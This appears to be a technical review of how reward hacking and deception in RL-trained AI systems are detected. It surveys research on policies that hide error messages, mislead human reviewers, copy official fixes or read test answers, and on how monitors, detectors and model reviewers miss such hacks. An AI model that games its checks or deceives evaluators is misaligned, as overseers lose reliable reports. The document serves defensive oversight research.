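The 2017 robot hand fooled people because they could not see depth. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of problem into a theorem about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward learned from people's choices. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

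- The policy has access to the whole situation, but the person sees only an observation of it, such as a log or a camera image. The same situation always produces the same observation.
- The person forms a belief about what happened, and more often chooses the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief.
- The training method treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, and it has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

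Write *G*(*s*) for the true value of a rollout *s*, *O*(*s*) for what the person sees of it, and *B* for the person's belief about which rollout lies behind that observation. Training then learns the value that the rollout appears to have:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

Let *J* be a policy's average true value and *J*<sub>obs</sub> its average apparent value. The gap between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

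$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J* than the policy that is truly best, assuming that neither is best on both measures. Its gap is therefore larger, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible.

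In their first example, an agent that can hide error messages installs software while a person reads the log. Suppose the person values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped step at 0. When the log is silent, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the step. The person therefore values a silent log at −0.6, so the agent gets more reward for hiding the error than for showing it. This changes only if the person puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. But in a second example, a person who is too suspicious of silence teaches the agent to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

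The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it assumes unlimited data, which real training never has. Lang and colleagues also concede that people do not choose as the model assumes, but they expect real choices to cause problems at least as bad. The most useful exception is a person who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. They would judge its average value correctly despite seeing only part of each rollout. Blinding should therefore hide which policy produced a clip, but not the list of tricks the team has already found.

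A reviewer who looks at the same eight frames as a VLM can't see what those frames leave out either, which is why we advised using a second camera angle earlier. For an agent that uses software, the reviewer should check the resulting files as well as the agent's log.

### How often people accept wrong answers

People make mistakes even when the evidence is in front of them. The best-known measurements of this come from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests.

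Thirty-five reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
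|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became hardly any more accurate. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

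Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training set-up had serious faults. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model, and the reward models never received the passage. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but hardly for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

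They repeated only the experiment with the general reward model, not the human study. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy returned to near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated reviewers who have no time to check long documents.

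The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it does not undo the human results, since reviewers accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after the model's training. The experiment is best read as a study of what happens when the scorer lacks the information it needs, as a VLM with one camera often does.

Chandna and colleagues also found that when they repeated the original experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting model had answered B in 88.5% of cases, which that team had not known. Reviewers could not have seen these patterns in single answers, but they can find them at once by counting the answers, however persuasive each argument is.

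Explanations can mislead people even when the model wasn't trained on approval. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a task on which the AI was right half the time. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when people saw arguments on both sides. A reviewer can therefore judge the result before reading the policy's account of it, or ask another model to argue against the result.

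### When inspection becomes part of training

The people in Lang and colleagues' theorem supply the reward. An inspector does not, so training exerts no direct pressure to find what fools the inspector. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows with a simple calculation why this matters. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a good policy, and that a check passes 90% of good policies and 10% of bad ones. If the team keeps the check until the end and discards every run that fails, the chance that a surviving policy is good is

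$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the team puts the check into the reward instead, and bad policies can easily learn to pass it, the chance that a passing policy is good falls back to about 10%. If the check stays separate, only 18% of runs pass, so the team will need five or six runs on average to get one that does. A separate check also helps much less when good policies are rare. If 1% of runs are good and a good policy is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, a policy that passes has only a 2% chance of being good.

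The protection weakens once a team uses reviewers' findings in the reward. Teams that add a criterion against self-praise, or train on a scorer built from visible defects, are right to use what they found. But the policy can then learn to satisfy the criterion or scorer without getting any better, so a clean result on it means less. As *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out, what a team leaves out of training determines what it can still measure. A team can turn some reviewers' findings into rewards and reserve other reviewers, with their own criteria, for the final check. Choosing among dozens of checkpoints by reviewers' approval also creates some optimization pressure, though much less than training on that approval.

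Training can also make reviewers' judgements less reliable when they don't supply the reward, if the scorer resembles them. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came instead from two tests per program, which the researchers designed to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63). Training on this reward led the reviewers to accept more faulty programs. Image scorers trained on people's preferences could have the same effect on anyone who judges pictures by general appeal. The inspector should therefore rely on evidence other than the kind of judgement the scorer imitates. For the programs, that meant the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, which exposed faults that the reviewers' own tests had missed.

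## What inspection costs as training grows, and what can be automated

Blind labelling by independent reviewers takes time, and a training run produces outputs much faster than people can look at them. Two published experiments show how quickly the hours of reviewing accumulate.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, which makes 100,000 episodes. They saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps, or about 78 per run. Suppose a reviewer watches 100 clips from every checkpoint and needs 10 seconds per clip, including the label. One run then takes

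$$78 \times 100 \times 10\ \text{s} = 78{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 22\ \text{hours}$$

Each of the small text runs by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers. At 30 seconds per answer, a full-time reader would need 16 weeks to read the answers from one run.

| What the reviewer looks at | Outputs | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint for each of 8 humanoid tasks | 800 | 10 s | 2.2 hours |
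| Every checkpoint of one humanoid run | 7,800 | 10 s | 22 hours |
| Every checkpoint of 32 runs (8 tasks, 4 seeds) | 249,600 | 10 s | 693 hours |
| Every answer in one text run | 76,800 | 30 s | 640 hours |
| Every answer in all 46 text runs | 3,532,800 | 30 s | 29,440 hours |

The first row shows what Rocamonde and colleagues did for their main results. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) paid software engineers $20 an hour to review the work of coding agents. At that rate, reading one text run would cost $12,800.

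Inspectors can read a random sample instead of every output. The sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on how much the policy has produced. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly sampled answers contain no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 1%, whether the sample came from 76,800 answers or 76 million. A larger run takes more work to inspect mainly because it has more checkpoints, tasks or seeds, and each needs its own sample.

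### Longer outputs and harder ones

Sampling does not reduce the time needed to inspect each item, which grows with the item's length. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark of 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, reading that log from start to finish would take about 12 hours.

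People rarely read such logs at an even pace, so recorded review times are a better guide. The table draws on four projects. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers looked for invented information in the logs of industrial agents, and in *Counsel* (2026), they checked errors that a model had flagged. In *TRAIL* (2025), people labeled errors step by step. *AgentHorizon* (2026) used screen recordings of people, rather than agents, doing long computer tasks.

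| Source | Material | Review time per item |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Industrial agents, with a model's verdict attached | 8–12 minutes |
| *Counsel* | Agents using tools (τ-bench) | about 20 minutes |
| *Counsel* | Agents writing data-analysis code | about 30 minutes |
| *TRAIL* | Agents answering research questions | 30 minutes, or 110 with verification |
| *TRAIL* | Agents fixing software | 40 minutes, or 120 with verification |
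| *AgentHorizon* | Screen recordings averaging 12 minutes | 102 minutes, or 189 with later reviews |

None of these reviewers was looking only for reward hacking, so a narrower search might go faster. Even so, a budget based on running time could be far too low. The initial review in *AgentHorizon* took almost nine times as long as the recording. The whole project, including making the recordings, had a budget of 1,960 hours but used 6,077, because calibrating the reviewers led to extra rounds of review. Extra rounds may also change little. The four verification rounds in *TRAIL* took 80 minutes per log and changed between 5% and 6% of the segments they covered.

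Labels also become less reliable as logs get longer. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science searched long logs of failed agents for the step that caused the failure. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. A team that wants to know when an exploit began within an episode may therefore need several readers per log.

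The need for expert reviewers is the hardest to reduce, because a team can hire more general reviewers but there may be only one person who knows a task well enough to judge it. One hack in HackBench forces a classifier's predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set, which someone unfamiliar with machine learning could mistake for routine tuning. Li and colleagues also mention a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where agents stopped training the moment they reached the target. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish such brittle gains from legitimate ones.

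### What researchers gave up

Rocamonde and colleagues wanted to know whether removing irrelevant parts of an image's vector helped small CLIP models more than large ones. They wrote that a more thorough study was infeasible because it would require too much human evaluation. Testing eight tasks with four CLIP models and four strengths of this adjustment would have produced 128 policies and 12,800 clips, or about 36 hours of viewing at 10 seconds each. A large team could manage that, but one author was doing the labelling, and this was a side question.

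As a substitute, they used the set of labelled states from their comparison of CLIP models. The images came from every checkpoint of their highest-scoring run, and the same labels could be used to test any number of scorers. But such a set only measures how well a scorer judges states that one policy reached. A policy trained on another scorer may find an exploit that isn't in the set.

The time human labeling takes also explains why *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* relied on a VLM to judge its hundreds of checkpoints. If we assume 200 checkpoints, 320 test questions each and 30 seconds per answer, people would have needed 533 hours to label every answer. A person could still check the VLM by labeling 200 randomly chosen answers, which would take under two hours at the same pace and give a rough estimate of how often the VLM is wrong.

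For *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had three experts label 2,156 of 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. For the rest, they relied on agreement among their own automatic detectors. They acknowledge that this is circular and report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes.

Other teams have a model read the logs first. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 logs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps, too many to label entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, then two people reviewed each failed log in full and settled the labels. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, but some of that agreement may have come from the model because both had seen the same draft. In *LongRCA Bench*, where agreement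 was much lower, the model supplied only factual summaries and no opinion about the cause. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but a team that measures agreement should have some logs labelled without a draft.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) used a similar method for failed web searches, whose logs averaged 73 messages. A model flagged suspicious passages, and a reviewer could accept, move or discard each suggestion. This saves a lot of reading, but a reviewer who checks only the flagged passages will miss any problems elsewhere in the log.

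### People discover, programs count

Usually a person discovers an exploit and a program counts how often it occurs. The program may be a fixed rule, a statistical detector or a model reviewer, meaning a language model or VLM that labels outputs but does not supply the reward.

Rules require the fewest resources and work well when an exploit has a recognisable form. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules for their 14 kinds of worthless answer. The rules correctly classified all 6,123 labelled test examples and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. They achieve this by flagging an answer only when the worthless pattern dominates it, which exempts any answer with real mathematical work. They would therefore miss an answer that contained half a derivation followed by self-praise.

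Shihab and colleagues combined six statistical detectors, including one that compares the reward with a measure of the true objective and another that flags unusual sequences of actions. On the expert-labelled episodes, the detectors flagged 81.7% of the hacks (recall), and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks (precision).

Those figures depend on how common hacking is. The experts found it in 21.3% of episodes, which implies that the detectors flagged about 6.1% of the honest ones. If only 1% of episodes were hacks, precision would be

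$$\frac{0.817 \times 0.01}{0.817 \times 0.01 + 0.061 \times 0.99} \approx 12\%$$

and about seven of every eight flags would be false alarms. A detector that works well late in training, when an exploit has spread, may therefore waste reviewers' time early on. The detectors also need a measure of the true objective, which a team that relies on a VLM for its reward usually doesn't have.

Models can review outputs without such a measure, and they can apply a definition that would be hard to write as a rule. A scorer built from labelled defects, such as ArtifactReward, does the same for images.

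### How often model reviewers are wrong

Error rates vary widely. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested model reviewers on agents solving contest programming problems. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's log and the reported result for a few dozen attempts at 26 tasks, and asked whether each attempt was a hack. The table compares their results with those for HackBench and for TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues' dataset of 517 conversations with coding agents. The F1 scores in the table combine precision and recall into one number.

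| Source | What the model had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie* | Unambiguous contest problems | 1 false alarm, no known misses |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Coding conversations, one at a time | F1 of 45% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The same, in groups | F1 of 63% |
| Li and colleagues | Which commands in a long research log were hacks | F1 of 65% |
| *BenchShield* | Agent logs without other records | Missed 65% of hacks, flagged 62.5% of honest attempts |

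Except for *BenchShield*'s, these results are from the best model tested. The contest problems were short, with a clear boundary between solving and cheating. *EvilGenie* predicts that larger programs and vaguer goals will be harder, and many of its model reviewers made mistakes on a problem that contained an incorrect test.

The *BenchShield* result is worse than chance. The model had no record of what happened outside the agent's view, such as whether an attempt to tamper with the grading had affected the score. People who judged these cases also cited the grader's code and the outcome record. A model reviewer needs those files too, so the first remedy for poor verdicts is to supply better evidence.

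*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had agents build prediction models from data with a planted shortcut, which raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test set. Two model reviewers saw the agent's code and its scores on both sets, and this extra evidence probably helps to explain why they agreed on 93.6% of attempts. On one task the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, and one reviewer called 11.7% of attempts hacks while the other called 21.0%. Agents on this task often read the test answers. Under the instructions, this alone did not count as a hack, so the reviewers had to decide when it had shaped the final result.

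The TRACE figures average the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations. Since the dataset has almost equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%, so the best model did no better than chance when it saw one conversation at a time. The errors were still systematic. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Models did much better when they could compare conversations, and better still when most of the conversations in the group were honest. So a team can show the model reviewer several of the initial policy's answers beside the one in question.

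Models were fairly good at recognising tampering with tests but much worse at recognising solutions that followed a request literally while defeating its purpose. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, wrote the TRACE conversations and three engineers checked them, so the rates for real training runs could differ.

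HackBench sets a stricter task, because the model has to name the exact commands. If a log has one hacked command and the model names it along with an innocent one, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. A model that scores 65% may therefore still often point the reader to roughly the right place. But every log in the benchmark contains a hack, so the score doesn't measure false alarms on honest logs. Only 41 logs contain hacks that the agents committed themselves, and people confirmed these after a model had picked out candidates. Hacks that the screening model missed never entered the benchmark, which may make the results look better than they should.

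### Exploits that nobody has described

The main objection to automated checking is that a check finds only what someone told it to find. For example, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents on SWE-bench, where the task is to fix faults in real software, that searched the project's version history and copied the official fix. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labelled the action a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

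A model reviewer may also share the scorer's blind spots, and choosing one from a different model family only partly solves this. Prasad and colleagues had GLM-5.2, whose family had no agents in the study, judge every attempt again. It labelled 59.5% as hacks, against an average of 57.1% for the two original reviewers, neither of which had been noticeably lenient towards agents from its own family. This largely removes the suspicion of favouritism, but models from different families can still make the same mistakes. The three best models on TRACE came from three developers and agreed on 90.9% of verdicts. Even the best of them was often wrong, so they must have shared many errors.

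Another answer is to search without a definition. Zhong and colleagues built a tool, also called Hodoscope, that compares groups of agents and shows a person what is distinctive about each:

1. A language model summarises every action in two short lines, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and the tool places them on a flat map with similar actions close together.
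3. The tool calculates where one group's actions are unusually dense compared with those of the other groups.
4. A reviewer opens a few actions from those regions and decides whether they are harmless.

For *K* groups, the quantity in step 3 is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where *f̂*<sub>*g*</sub>(*p*) is the density of group *g*'s actions at point *p* on the map. With two groups, it is simply one density minus the other. A team training a policy already has two suitable groups, the initial policy's rollouts and the current policy's.

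The tool found a previously unreported exploit in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. The original code was still in the version history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points. In three tests, the tool's ordering led to a confirmed hack after an average of 1, 3 and 4 actions, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. Each discovery took the researchers less than ten minutes.

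These averages assume that the reviewer recognises the hack on sight, and all three tests involved software agents. The method does not highlight an exploit that is equally common in both groups, and one that occurs in a single rollout may not form a visible cluster.

Once people have found an exploit, they can describe it to a model reviewer, but this can make the reviewer miss more hacks. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already asked the model to look for it. The weakest model improved slightly. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 86% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% without the examples, but 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own judgement. It is safer to run one prompt that describes the known exploits and another with an open question, and to compare the results of both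 with human labels.

The last method is for people to read a random sample of all outputs, including those that no check has flagged. It is the only one that does not depend on a model's judgment or an earlier description of the exploit. It will probably miss rare exploits, and people can be fooled too, but it gives a rough estimate of how much the automated checks miss.

### A plan for ten hours a week

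Suppose a team completes one run like those of Lyu and colleagues each week, with 76,800 short answers and a checkpoint every 50 steps. Rules and a model reviewer from a different family than the scorer check every answer. The team has 600 minutes of human time, which it could spend in this order:

| Job | Amount | Time each | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the initial and current policies on the same prompts | 40 pairs | 90 s | 60 |
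| Browse clusters of answers that the initial policy rarely produced | | | 30 |
| Read top-scoring answers and those on which two scorers disagree | 120 answers | 1 min | 120 |
| Have a specialist check technical answers | 6 answers | 10 min | 60 |
| Write or revise definitions and automated checks | | | 90 |
| Check answers that the automated checks flagged | 60 answers | 1 min | 60 |
| Label a random sample with scores and flags hidden | 300 answers | 30 s | 150 |
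| Have a second reviewer label part of that sample | 60 answers | 30 s | 30 |
| Total | | | 600 |

The search comes before the labelling so that reviewers know about any new exploits when they label the random sample. That sample should include 50 answers from each of the six checkpoints. If all 300 are clean, the average exploit rate over the run is probably below 1%, though the rate at any one checkpoint could be as high as 6%.

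The last three jobs together give an estimate of the exploit rate. Suppose the automated checks flag 4% of the answers, or 3,072, and reviewers confirm 45 of the 60 they look at. About 2,300 flagged answers are then real exploits, which is 3% of the run. Around 288 answers in the random sample will be unflagged. If none of them is an exploit, the checks are probably missing exploits in no more than 1% of answers, and the overall rate is between about 3% and 4%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 45 out of 60. If five are exploits, the checks missed roughly 1,280 across the run, over a third of the total, and the following week's first job should be to find out what those five have in common.

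If the team is short of time one week, it should cut the review of flagged answers before the random sample, especially if the checks have been accurate for several weeks. After a change to the scorer, the prompt or the rubric, it should move time into searching, because new exploits may have replaced the known ones. If each video clip takes 10 seconds to watch, the 150 minutes set aside for the random sample would cover 900 clips, enough for 100 from each of nine checkpoints or tasks.

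Long agent logs need a different plan because each takes 40 minutes to read. A reviewer could read six random logs in full (240 minutes), and a second reviewer could repeat two of them (80). Another 120 minutes would cover 12 flagged logs in which a model has marked the suspicious passage. That leaves 60 minutes for browsing clusters and 100 for definitions and questions to specialists. If all six random logs are clean, the team can rule out only exploit rates above about 39%, so it has to estimate the rate from automated checks and use the full readings mainly to find what those checks miss.
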